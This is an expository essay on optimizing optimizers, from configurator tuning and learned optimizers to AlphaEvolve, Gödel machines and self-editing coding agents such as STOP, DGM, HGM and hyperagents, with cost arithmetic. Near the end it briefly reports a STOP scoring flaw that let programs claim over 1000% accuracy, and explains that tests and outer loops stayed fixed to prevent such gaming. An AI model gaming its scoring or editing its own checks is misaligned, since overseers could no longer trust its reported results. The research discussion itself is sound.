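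*Configuring irace using surrogate configuration benchmarks* (Dang, Pérez Cáceres and colleagues, 2017) uses the configurator irace to tune irace itself. One test problem is to find good values for the 26 parameters of SPEAR, a program that solves logic problems. One run of irace, which tests parameter values in 5,000 runs of SPEAR, takes two CPU days (two days on one processor). Tuning irace with 5,000 of these runs takes 27.5 CPU years. Even if tuning made irace instantaneous, users would have to run it 5,000 times on such problems to recover that time.

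Dang and colleagues avoided this by replacing SPEAR with a *surrogate*, a statistical model that predicts how well a given setting will do on a given problem. The tuning then took 7.5 CPU days. If the tuned irace took half as long as before, it would save a day per run and make up for the tuning time after eight runs.

The 7.5 days don't include the time to collect the surrogate's data, which came from running 1,000 random settings on each of 765 problems. The two-day figure implies that SPEAR takes about 35 seconds per run on average, and at that speed the data took about 300 CPU days. The true figure may be higher, because random settings are probably slower than the ones irace concentrates on. An earlier project had already collected the data, so these researchers didn't have to. Someone without the data would need more than 300 runs of the faster irace to save computing time overall.

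Dang and colleagues reported a clear potential improvement over the default settings. The best tuned versions searched more intensively than the default. They also tested tuned versions on real programs, including SPEAR, the commercial optimizer CPLEX and a program for the travelling salesman problem, and reported mixed results. A setting that does well on predicted running times may do so partly because of errors in the predictions, which would explain some of the difference between the predicted and real results.

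*Towards Assessing the Impact of Bayesian Optimization's Own Hyperparameters* (Lindauer, Feurer and colleagues, 2019) studied *Bayesian optimization*, another widely used optimizer. This method builds a statistical model of the results so far, uses it to pick the next setting to try, and updates the model with the result. It suits problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or other resources, such as choosing the settings for training a neural network. The versions in the experiment had between 15 and 24 settings of their own.

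The test problems were 10 artificial functions, 10 cases of tuning a standard classification program on different datasets, and 6 cases of tuning small neural networks. The last two groups used surrogates instead of real training. Each run of Bayesian optimization had 100 trials. The level-2 optimizer was a configurator called SMAC, which the researchers ran 20 times for up to two days each. They chose not to use Bayesian optimization at level 2 because building its models there would have taken a great deal of computation.

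When SMAC tuned Bayesian optimization separately for each problem, the results improved substantially in every group. But someone with a new problem can't spend 40 days of computing on tuning an optimizer that will run 100 trials. The more useful test was to tune on all but one of the problems in a group and then try the settings on the one left out. In 5 of 9 such comparisons, the tuned settings were significantly better than the defaults. They were somewhat worse than settings tuned on the problem itself. Settings tuned on a different group of problems still beat the defaults in most cases, which surprised the researchers, but were often clearly worse than settings from the same group.

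The measure in this study makes the gains look larger than they would in money or accuracy. Lindauer and colleagues scored each run by the logarithm of its distance from the best possible result. On this scale, going from 10% short of the best to 1% short counts as much as going from 1% to 0.1%, although the first improvement is worth ten times as much if the payoff is accuracy or profit. A substantial gain on this scale is therefore compatible with a flat peak.

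They also found why tuning helped on Branin, a common artificial test function. With the tuned settings, the optimizer went straight to one of the best points instead of spreading its trials over the whole range, as it did with the defaults. This works on Branin because all of its low points are equally low, so the optimizer can't get stuck in a bad one. On a function with many misleading low points, the same settings would do worse. They warned that tuning on a single function risks fitting the optimizer to that function alone.

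### Stacking gradient descent

A level-2 optimizer can avoid repeating whole runs if it adjusts the level-1 optimizer while that is still working. Programs usually train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the network's parameters θ a small step in the direction that reduces the error f most quickly:

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> − α<sub>t</sub>∇f(θ<sub>t</sub>).

Here α<sub>t</sub> is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step (this α is unrelated to the α in Ortega and colleagues). People normally find a good learning rate by trying several. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) use a second gradient descent to adjust the learning rate of the first. The second has a learning rate too, which a third can adjust, and so on for as many levels as the user likes.

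For example, suppose a program has to bring a single number from 10 to 0, and the error is half the square of the number. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01, it gets to 9.0 after ten steps, and with a rate of 0.1 it gets to 3.5. Now suppose the program also adds 0.001 times the product of the last two gradients to the learning rate after each step, so the rate rises as long as the gradients have the same sign. It then gets to 0.51 after ten steps from a starting rate of 0.01, and to 0.35 from a starting rate of 0.1. The tenfold difference in the starting rate matters much less, and each step needs only two more multiplications and an addition.

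The user now has to choose the 0.001 instead. This setting still matters, because with half that value and a starting rate of 0.01, the program only gets to 1.8. Chandra and colleagues found that as they stacked more of these optimizers, the results became significantly less sensitive to the setting at the top, which saved the user from searching for a good value. This gain is separate from any improvement in the final result, and it may be worth very little to someone who already has a good learning rate.

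### Learned optimizers

Researchers have also tried to replace gradient descent's formula. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) proposed a *learned optimizer*, a program with its own parameters that takes in the gradients and outputs changes to the network. Another optimizer trains these parameters to make the learned optimizer better at training networks. This training happens once, and the learned optimizer can then train any number of networks, so the case for this approach depends heavily on reuse.

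The largest attempt was Google's VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained on many kinds of small learning task, including image classifiers and language models of various sizes. The training took 4,000 TPU-months, or 333 years on one of Google's machine-learning chips. Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO, which has no settings to tune, usually did better than a standard optimizer tuned with 1,000 trials on each problem. In their tests, the common optimizer Adam, with a tuned learning rate, needed more than four times as many steps to match VeLO's result after 10,000 steps on half of the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14%.

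Taken at face value, these figures imply that VeLO saves 999 chip-hours on a network that one chip can train in an hour, because a single run replaces 1,000 trials. After about 2,900 such networks, it would have saved as much compute as its own training used. But few people tune with 1,000 trials, and the later trials in a long series usually add little. If VeLO replaced only ten trials, it would have to train more than 300,000 such networks to save that much.

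*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) independently tested VeLO on training tasks from MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks. VeLO did need tuning for each problem, did not necessarily find better solutions than its competitors, and did not reduce the training error faster. It also needs the number of training steps set in advance, because it uses that number to calculate how much training remains. If VeLO is no faster than the alternatives, reusing it cannot make up for the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it.

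The two sets of results come from different tasks, so both may be correct. Metz and colleagues measured VeLO mainly on their own test suite. The tuned versions of Bayesian optimization had the same weakness, doing best on problems like the ones SMAC had tuned them on. A level-2 optimizer's search is worthwhile only if its result is used on many later tasks, but the more varied those tasks are, the less likely the result is to fit them. People had also spent many years improving the competing methods in the independent test, so there may have been little left to gain.

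### AlphaEvolve and the limit of a small share

Since 2025, the best-known optimizers of optimizers have used language models to rewrite code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program. The system runs and automatically scores each changed version, then keeps the good ones as starting points for further changes. It can work only on problems where a computer can score the solutions.

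One of these problems came from the training of Gemini, the language models that AlphaEvolve uses. Training a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the chips work faster if a program divides each multiplication into pieces of the right size. To choose the sizes, engineers either ran a search for every new shape of table or wrote a rule by hand. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by testing candidates on half of the shapes that users had needed, and the researchers checked the best one on the other half.

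According to Google DeepMind (2025), the new rule made this operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The operation's original share of training time can be estimated from these figures using Amdahl's law. If "23% faster" means that the operation takes 23% less time, its share was about 4.3%. If it means that the operation does 23% more work per second, it takes 18.7% less time and its share was about 5.3%. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the operation's time to zero, total training time would have fallen by only 4% to 5%.

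A 1% saving can still be worthwhile, since it comes to $1 million on a training run that costs $100 million. Google DeepMind also said that the search took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. The effort of searching fell much more than the training time did. When searches take less effort, smaller improvements become worth looking for. A saving that helps to train the next model could also compound in principle, although 1% per round is slow.

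In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications of single numbers. For matrices of complex numbers, nobody improved on it for 56 years, and earlier search methods had got stuck. AlphaEvolve acted as a level-2 optimizer by changing a search program instead of searching for a better method directly. After 15 successive changes, the program found a method with 48 multiplications. This saves only 2%, but the method also works on blocks of a larger matrix. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it can be applied at five levels of nested blocks, which saves about 10%.

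On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Many of the improvements were small, such as lowering one bound in number theory from 0.380926 to 0.380924. For most of these problems too, it worked on search programs instead of looking for the answer directly. The programs that did well early made large gains from random starting points, and those that did well later made fine adjustments to nearly finished answers. A search method that works well far from the optimum may work poorly close to it, so a level-2 optimizer can remain useful as the search goes on.

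AlphaEvolve also has a further level, in which a language model improves the instructions given to the models that propose changes. With this level turned off and the same amount of computing, the system did noticeably worse at finding algorithms for multiplying matrices. This problem was hard enough that the lower levels alone fell well short of the optimum. The researchers ran each version three times on each target. They tested this level on only one kind of problem, so the result may not carry over to easier ones.

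Google DeepMind (2026) reported that it now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its chips. It also said that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Digital Today's *Google DeepMind releases one year results for AlphaEvolve* added that the payments company Klarna had doubled its training speed for large models of the type used for language. These are a company's claims about its own product. Still, if Klarna's figure refers to its total training time, the parts that AlphaEvolve improved must have taken up at least half of that time, compared with about a twentieth for the operation in Gemini. This is most likely because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training much more thoroughly, leaving less for AlphaEvolve to find.

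## Programs that rewrite their own improvement procedure

AlphaEvolve's designers decided how many levels to stack, but however many they add, nothing in the system improves the top one. A program could avoid this problem if it had only one level and could edit every part of itself, including the part that looks for edits. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) presents a theoretical design for such a program, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed self-referential formulas in 1931.

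### The Gödel machine

The machine is a computer that runs for a limited number of steps, which Schmidhuber calls its life. It receives inputs from its environment, and some of them are rewards. At any time t, its goal is to maximize

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each step, T is the last step of its life, and E is an average over what the environment might do. Every step the machine spends on thinking is a step of that life, so u already takes the cost of deliberation into account.

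The initial program, p, has two main parts, an ordinary problem solver (possibly a poor one) that earns the rewards and a *proof searcher*. It also contains axioms, which the searcher may assume. They describe what each hardware instruction does to the machine's memory, what its actions cost, what the programmer knows about the environment, and what u is. They also include the text of p itself. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

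The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The proof has to end in a theorem of the form

u(switch to the new program at time t<sub>1</sub>) > u(keep running p at time t<sub>1</sub>).

The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something it has read from its own memory, so it can't write a line that doesn't follow. When the searcher proves a theorem of this form, a short routine checks that t<sub>1</sub> is still ahead, waits until then, and hands control to the new program. The new program may overwrite any of the old software, including the solver, the axioms and the searcher. If t<sub>1</sub> has already passed, the machine doesn't switch, because a proof about switching at t<sub>1</sub> may not hold for a later time.

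The first searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and each additional bit in a program's length halves its share of the running time. Suppose a 20-bit program would write a suitable proof in 1,000 steps. Its share is about one millionth, so the searcher finds the proof within about two billion steps. If the shortest suitable program had 40 bits, the search could take a million times as long. But the searcher is part of p, so the machine may also find a proof that it should replace the searcher with a faster one.

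### Why one decision covers every level

A machine that accepted any improvement it found might take a small one and miss a larger one. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 10 an hour. It has found program A, which earns 11 an hour but has no proof searcher. If it keeps searching for another 100 hours, it will find program B, which earns 15 an hour. It could also switch to a version of A that keeps the searcher.

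| Choice now | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Switch to A without the searcher | 1,000 × 11 = 11,000 |
| Keep running p, switch to B after 100 hours | 100 × 10 + 900 × 15 = 14,500 |
| Switch to A with the searcher, then to B after 100 hours | 100 × 11 + 900 × 15 = 14,600 |

The machine can't prove that it should switch to A without the searcher, because that is false, but it may be able to prove that it should switch to A with the searcher. If B were 900 hours away, waiting for it would yield only 10,500, and switching to A would be worthwhile even without the searcher.

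Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* states that if a Gödel machine's axioms are consistent and it proves that it should switch to a new program, then switching now has a higher expected payoff than waiting for its searcher to find something else. If the machine instead keeps running its current program p, the searcher goes on producing candidates and the machine adopts any that it proves worthwhile. The value of continuing therefore already includes every later rewrite that p would have made. If waiting for one of them were better, the claim that switching has the higher payoff would be false, and a consistent set of true axioms could not prove it.

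The same inequality applies at every level. Changes to the solver, the searcher and the way the machine improves its searcher are all changes to p, and the machine evaluates each by its effect on total reward, including through later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that all possible meta-levels "are collapsed into one". He needs only one program that can refer to all of itself, whereas Lipman found his fixed point by extending the levels past infinity.

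Proving the inequality doesn't always require working out both sides. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and changes nothing else, the machine only has to show that the time saved exceeds the few steps needed to make the change. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. A machine that controls a robot can prove that the robot should leave now and work out the route later.

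### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem depends on the axioms and on the initial definition of u. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is worthwhile. The machine may change its own goal, but only if the change scores better under the old goal. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

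The theorem also doesn't show that a machine should have a proof searcher. It compares switching with continuing to search, and both happen after the machine has spent time on the proof. If the searcher takes half of the machine's steps and never finds anything, the machine may earn only half of what the solver would have earned alone. One of the simplest rewrites that Schmidhuber mentions is a change in how the machine divides its time between solving and searching. Until the machine proves that such a change is worthwhile, it uses the division that its programmer chose, so a person first has to answer a question close to Horvitz and Breese's problem of how much time to spend on planning.

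Some improvements cannot be proved. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments the machine could never prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. This does not trouble him, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". In practice, limited time and memory matter more, since the machine can't use an improvement whose proof is too long for it to find.

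This last reply is weak, because people constantly adopt improvements they have tested but can't prove. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a program that uses a language model to write code. A tool for running tests may confuse the model if it was designed for a different setup, even though adding one seems an obvious improvement. Researchers can measure the tool's effect but can't derive it from axioms. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build a Gödel machine until language-model agents appeared, and those agents use tests instead of proofs.

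### Testing instead of proving

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example. STOP starts with a short program called an improver, which gives a language model a piece of code, asks for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then runs the improver on the improver's own code. It scores each new improver by its average result when improving solutions to some ordinary task, and the winner becomes the improver for the next round. STOP can rewrite only the improver, while the language model, the task and the scoring function stay the same.

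The task was to predict labels for ten-bit strings. Each label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even, and some of the example labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the first improver scored about 61%, and the average score rose over the first few rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, made in four rounds, and applied it unchanged to five new tasks.

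| New task | Score with the first improver | Score with the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| A string-editing puzzle | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Solving logic formulas | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Labelling bit strings without errors | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The gains transferred, although the second was tiny. These comparisons don't show how much of the gains came from letting each improver edit the next, since the original might have found similar improvements if it had done all the editing.

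STOP also has no protection against getting worse, which the Gödel machine's proofs were supposed to provide. With the weaker model GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%, and the average score fell. Some changes did little harm to short solutions but damaged the improver, which then had to make the next edit. Zelikman and colleagues don't report the cost of a run, but they warn that it grows much faster than the cost of using the resulting improver. Each candidate improver has to improve several solutions before it gets a score, much as a configurator that tunes another configurator has to run it from start to finish.

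Zhang, Hu and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM) applies the same idea to a complete coding agent. The first agent is a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. At each step, the DGM picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few working descendants. A separate model reads the logs of that agent's failed tasks and proposes one new feature, which the agent adds to its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. The DGM can change the agent's tools, instructions and working methods, but not the language model, the rule for picking agents, the tests, or the step that proposes features.

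After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On the full set of Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also ran versions with one feature removed and scored them on part of each set.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
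| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the first agent raised the score by 19 points by editing other agents. Letting the improved agents do the editing added another 11. On Polyglot, the system solved 19 of 50 tasks when improved agents did the editing and 14 when the first agent did. That gap could be partly luck, though three runs of the full Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) averaged 40.7% and varied by only a few points.

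### What the extra level costs

One SWE-bench run of the full DGM took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The version in which the first agent did all the editing cost about $10,000 and gained 19 points, or roughly $530 per point. Self-editing added a substantial 11 points for the other $12,000, or roughly $1,090 per point, about twice the price. The researchers compared runs with the same number of steps, so the cheaper version might have come closer with another $12,000, but they think it would not have, because its gains faded early.

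Most of the money probably went into testing. Running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, compared with only $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model. About 51% of the agents that the DGM produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the cheaper version, where the first agent did the editing. If all of these took the 60-task SWE-bench test, testing cost about $14,400 in the full version and $9,100 in the cheaper one. Much of the price difference would then come from the full version producing more working agents to test. The DGM uses its search resources to run tests, whereas the Gödel machine uses them to find proofs.

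Whether the extra $12,000 is worthwhile depends on how many tasks the agent will be used for. Suppose each additional task solved saves a company $20 of a programmer's time. An 11-point improvement then saves $2.20 per task on average, so the company needs about 5,500 tasks to recover the money. It would actually need more, because the better agents also tended to cost more to run.

The improvements must also hold up when the language model changes, since companies replace their models often. The best SWE-bench agent, which the DGM developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the first agent scored 19%. With o3-mini, it scored 33% and the first agent 23%. It also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%. The agent that the DGM developed on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred much less well. It solved 33.3% of the Polyglot tasks with Claude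 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 32.0% for the first agent, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe these results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the Polyglot agent's gains of just over one point would hardly justify the search.

### Choosing which version to build on

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that scores well on coding tasks will also be good at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often wrong, and that a mediocre agent may have much stronger descendants than a high-scoring one. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore evaluates an agent by its *clade*, the agent together with all its descendants.

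Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests, and its two descendants pass 2 and 3 of 10. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its descendants pass 6 and 7. A scores better by itself, but A's clade has passed 11 of 30 tests and B's 17 of 30, so the HGM is more likely to build on B. It chooses partly at random, so that agents with few test results still get a chance, and it relies more on the results as the budget runs out.

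The HGM also separates creating agents from testing them. The DGM tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the early ones. The HGM runs one task at a time and chooses which agent to test next. It creates a new agent when the number of tests so far, raised to a fixed power, is at least the number of agents. If the power is one half and there are 10 agents, it creates another once it has run 100 tests. This is the kind of metareasoning Russell and Wefald studied, with tests as the computations, though the HGM follows a general rule instead of estimating each test's value.

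Clade results correlated much more strongly with an agent's later potential (0.63 to 0.78) than the measures that the DGM and a similar system, SICA, relied on (0.27 to 0.44). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as always having the best agent so far do the next round of editing. On SWE-bench Verified, the HGM's best agent scored 56.67%, while the two older systems reached 50% and 53.33%. These scores are consistent with 34, 30 and 32 tasks solved out of 60. A difference of two or four tasks is small, so the more convincing result is that the HGM used 2.38 times less computing time. SICA also ran into repeated errors and stopped changing after using 45% of its budget. The HGM developed its best agent with a small model, GPT-5-mini, but when run with GPT-5 on a different set of tasks, that agent matched the best officially checked agents designed by people.

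Wang and colleagues also proved that a system that knew the true potential of every clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem relies on assumptions that remove most of the difficulty: proofs use none of the budget, every self-edit uses one unit, tests are repeatable, and only the final agent counts. Schmidhuber's machine, by contrast, has one life and uses part of it searching for proofs. The HGM approximates the Gödel machine's choices in a setting where deliberation uses none of the budget, so the theorem doesn't show how much deliberation is worthwhile.

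Like the DGM, the HGM can edit only the agents. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for choosing and testing those agents, so the HGM's improvement over the DGM came from people redesigning a part that the DGM couldn't edit.

### Making the editor editable

In 2026, researchers began to let programs change more of their own improvement procedure. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes MetaSkill-Evolve, in which a slow loop improves the instructions that control a faster one. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) discusses Meta<sup>n</sup>, which keeps adding layers until it meets a convergence test but builds every layer with the same fixed operation.

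In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed that a separate optimizer for the editor would only move the problem up a level, and that the DGM works because editing its own code is a coding task. An agent that gets better at writing poetry would not get better at editing itself. Their *hyperagent* is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. The meta agent also decides what to change, which in the DGM is done by a step its designers fixed in advance.

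On coding, this produced no measurable gain. The hyperagent version went from 14% to 34% on the Polyglot subset, while the original DGM had gone from 14% to 38%. The researchers then tried two other tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing a reward function, which is a formula for scoring a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. For the second task, the programs practised on making the robot walk forwards and were finally tested on making it raise its body as high as possible. Each version ran five times for 100 steps, and the table gives the median scores.

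| Version | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Hyperagent, but the first meta agent does all the editing | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| DGM after people adapted it to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent with an editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

An editable meta agent did significantly better than a fixed one on both jobs, partly because the starting agent was weak. That agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, and in a typical run the fixed meta agent never got past this. As with the shop whose analysts only copied the neighbours' prices, improving an optimizer helps most when the optimizer is poor. The editable version also had a higher median than the DGM that people had adapted by hand, so it could do without that adaptation. But the difference wasn't statistically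 significant, and five runs can detect only a very consistent one.

The best evidence that the meta agents had become better editors comes from a third job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers took hyperagents from the first two jobs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 steps to produce a grader. The median result improved from 0 to 0.630, but stayed at 0 with the original meta agent. Moving only the meta agent to the new job gave 0.620, and moving only the task agent gave 0.100. During the earlier runs, the meta agents had added tools for tracking scores across versions and a memory of what had worked. According to one note, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two.

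This head start saved search time but made little difference to the final score. After the meta agents had edited themselves for 200 steps, the experienced hyperagents scored 0.640 and those starting from scratch scored 0.610, which was not a significant difference. Starting from a good human-built grader also brought little improvement. On the full set of problems, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, and the average size of the grading errors hardly changed.

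### Which parts stay unoptimized, and why

None of the tested systems retrained its language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues wanted agents that could eventually rewrite their own training programs, but they left this for later in the DGM because training a model takes so much computing. They did not estimate how much it might help. The model clearly matters, because the DGM's best agent scored 9.5 points higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the Claude version used during its development. Zelikman and colleagues could query STOP's model but not alter it, so they could not have retrained it even with more computing.

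In their main experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues froze the outer loop, which picks the agents to edit, to isolate the effect of an editable meta agent. They also considered a fixed loop more stable and safer. In a preliminary trial, they let hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents, and they believe this is feasible. The HGM's savings suggest that this part was worth improving, at least once. The loop therefore stayed fixed because the program had no permission to change it, not because improving it wasn't worthwhile.

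The tests stayed fixed for a different reason. A flaw in an early version of STOP's scoring function let a program score more than 1000% accuracy by returning its answers in an unexpected shape. A system that could edit its own tests could get such scores much more easily, without becoming better at anything. The tests also define what counts as an improvement, so improving them differs from improving the search. Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite even its goal, but only after proving that the change is better according to the old goal. A system that relies on testing would need some other test to check the new one against.

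Only the Gödel machine is designed so that it can rewrite any part of its own software. What it leaves unoptimized depends on how much computation the proofs take and on what its axioms can prove. Nobody has run one long enough to see how much of itself it would change, and the programs that people have run all have an outermost level that they can't edit.

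## When the search for self-improvements stops paying

An agent allowed to edit every part of itself would still have to decide which edits to look for, because searching uses resources even when it finds nothing. For each part, it would have to compare the resources a search would use with what an improvement would save, just as the firm that considered hiring a consultant had to compare his fee with the savings from a better method.

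### The stopping condition

Let p be the chance that a search succeeds, s the saving each time the agent uses the improvement, n the number of uses within the horizon, and c the search cost. The search is worthwhile when

p × s × n > c.

Suppose an agent uses 1,000,000 hours of computing a year and will keep its present design for five years, for a total of 5,000,000 hours. A search that takes 10,000 hours has an even chance of finding a way to save 1%. Success would save 50,000 hours, so the search saves 25,000 hours on average and the agent should run it. Another search takes 5,000 hours and has an even chance of saving 0.01%. Success would save 500 hours, so this search saves only 250 hours on average, and the agent should leave that part of its design as it is. The improvement would have to stay in use for 100 years for the expected savings to equal the time spent searching.

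An agent seldom knows its horizon exactly. If the part has a one in five chance of being replaced each year, it lasts five years on average and the figures above still hold. If the chance is one in two, it lasts two years on average, and even the search for the 1% saving only breaks even.

The agent also has to estimate p and s, which takes computing. It shouldn't spend more than 250 hours estimating the value of a search that is worth 250 hours. By Amdahl's law, improving a part can't save more computing than the part uses. If a part uses 0.1% of the computing, removing it would save 5,000 hours. At even odds of success, the expected saving is at most 2,500 hours, so the agent can turn down a 5,000-hour search without studying the part.

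Savings that are too small to search for individually can add up to a lot. Suppose the agent has 1,000 parts like the one with the 0.01% saving. Together they could save about 10% of its computing, or 500,000 hours, but searching all of them would take 5,000,000. The agent is right to leave each of them alone, though it ends up far from the best design. With a tool that could search any such part in 100 hours, searching them all would take 100,000 hours and save 250,000 on average, so the tool would be worth building if that took less than 150,000 hours. The tool is a level-2 optimizer that recovers the computing spent on building it over many parts instead of many years.

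### Which search to try first

Sometimes an agent has several ideas for improving the same part but can use only one. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1979) worked out the best order in which to try such alternatives. In his model, Pandora faces closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and a fee for opening it. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward she finds.

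Weitzman gave each box a *reservation price*, which is the reward that Pandora would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between stopping and opening that one box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price, and stop when the best reward so far is above the price of every box still closed. If a box contains a reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise, and costs c to open, its reservation price is

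z = R − c/p.

Suppose the agent has an alternative to its search for the 1% saving. The alternative also takes 10,000 hours, and has a one in ten chance of finding a method that saves 4% and would replace the one that saves 1%.

| Search | Reward if it succeeds | Chance | Expected net gain alone | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely 1% saving | 50,000 | 1/2 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Unlikely 4% saving | 200,000 | 1/10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

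The agent should search for the unlikely saving first, even though the likely one is worth more by itself. If the first search succeeds, the agent can skip the second and keep the 10,000 hours it would have taken. Starting with the unlikely saving is worth 23,500 hours on average, compared with 22,500 for starting with the likely one.

In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies. One costs less, takes less time, has the higher average reward and carries less risk, yet the company should develop the other first because it has a one in five chance of a very large saving. The best order is worth 56.3 and the other 55.9, so an agent that chose the wrong order would lose less than 1%. As with the robot choosing which mineral to test for, most of the value comes from searching at all rather than from searching in the best order.

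A reservation price requires looking only one step ahead and depends only on its own box. That is enough to give the exact answer here because opening a box reveals everything about that box and nothing about the others. In other problems, looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too early. Weitzman warned that the rule doesn't readily generalize. It doesn't cover searches that the agent could abandon halfway or run in parallel, or cases where one search teaches the agent something about the next. It also doesn't cover improvements to different parts, whose savings add up, but there the agent can apply the stopping condition to each search separately.

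Pandora also has to open a box before she can take what is in it. An agent could install an edit without testing it, which saves effort, but the edit may turn out worse than expected. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, let the searcher take an unopened box and found that this may change both the order of the search and when it stops.

### More copies

The search for the 0.01% saving was not worth doing because a single agent would use the result too little. But 100 copies of a software agent can share one search. The expected saving then rises from 250 hours to 25,000, while the search still takes 5,000, so it becomes worth doing. The table shows the smallest saving that justifies a 5,000-hour search at even odds.

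| Copies | Computing over five years | Smallest worthwhile saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million hours | 0.2% |
| 100 | 500 million hours | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | 50 billion hours | 0.00002% |

A rational agent therefore leaves less unoptimized at larger scale, at least as a share of its computing. Suppose the possible improvements save 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, each half as much as the one before, and finding each one takes a 5,000-hour search with an even chance of success. A single agent stops after the 0.25% search, and the improvements it never looks for would have saved 0.25% in total. With 100 copies, six more searches are worthwhile, and the neglected improvements total 0.004%. Measured in hours, the neglected savings are 12,500 for the single agent and about 19,500 for the 100 copies, so they don't shrink.

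At any finite scale, some improvements will take more computing to find than they save, provided that every search uses at least some minimum amount c and that arbitrarily small improvements remain to be found. If N is all the computing that every copy will ever do, an improvement that saves a smaller share than c/N saves less than c, so it can't make up for its search even if success is certain. Some of the remaining improvements must be that small.

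Either condition can fail. A part may have no improvements left. If a processor adds two numbers in one step, no program can make it add them in fewer. A search may also take less effort as the improvements it finds get smaller, as happened when Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve. So it is logically possible for an agent to optimize everything, but an agent with many complicated parts will almost certainly leave something unoptimized.

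Copies also multiply the damage from a bad edit. Suppose the edit that saves 500 hours per copy has a one in 1,000 chance of a hidden fault that ruins a year's work. The expected loss is 1,000 hours per copy, twice the saving, so the edit isn't worthwhile for any number of copies. The agent could test the edit on a few copies first, replacing most of the risk with extra search time that can be spread over more copies.

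### Why an agent can't know that it has finished

Two results in the theory of computation limit an agent's ability to reach a point where no improvements remain and it can stop searching for good.

In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program. His *speedup theorem* shows that for any degree of speed-up, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but a finite number of inputs. The replacement can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end.

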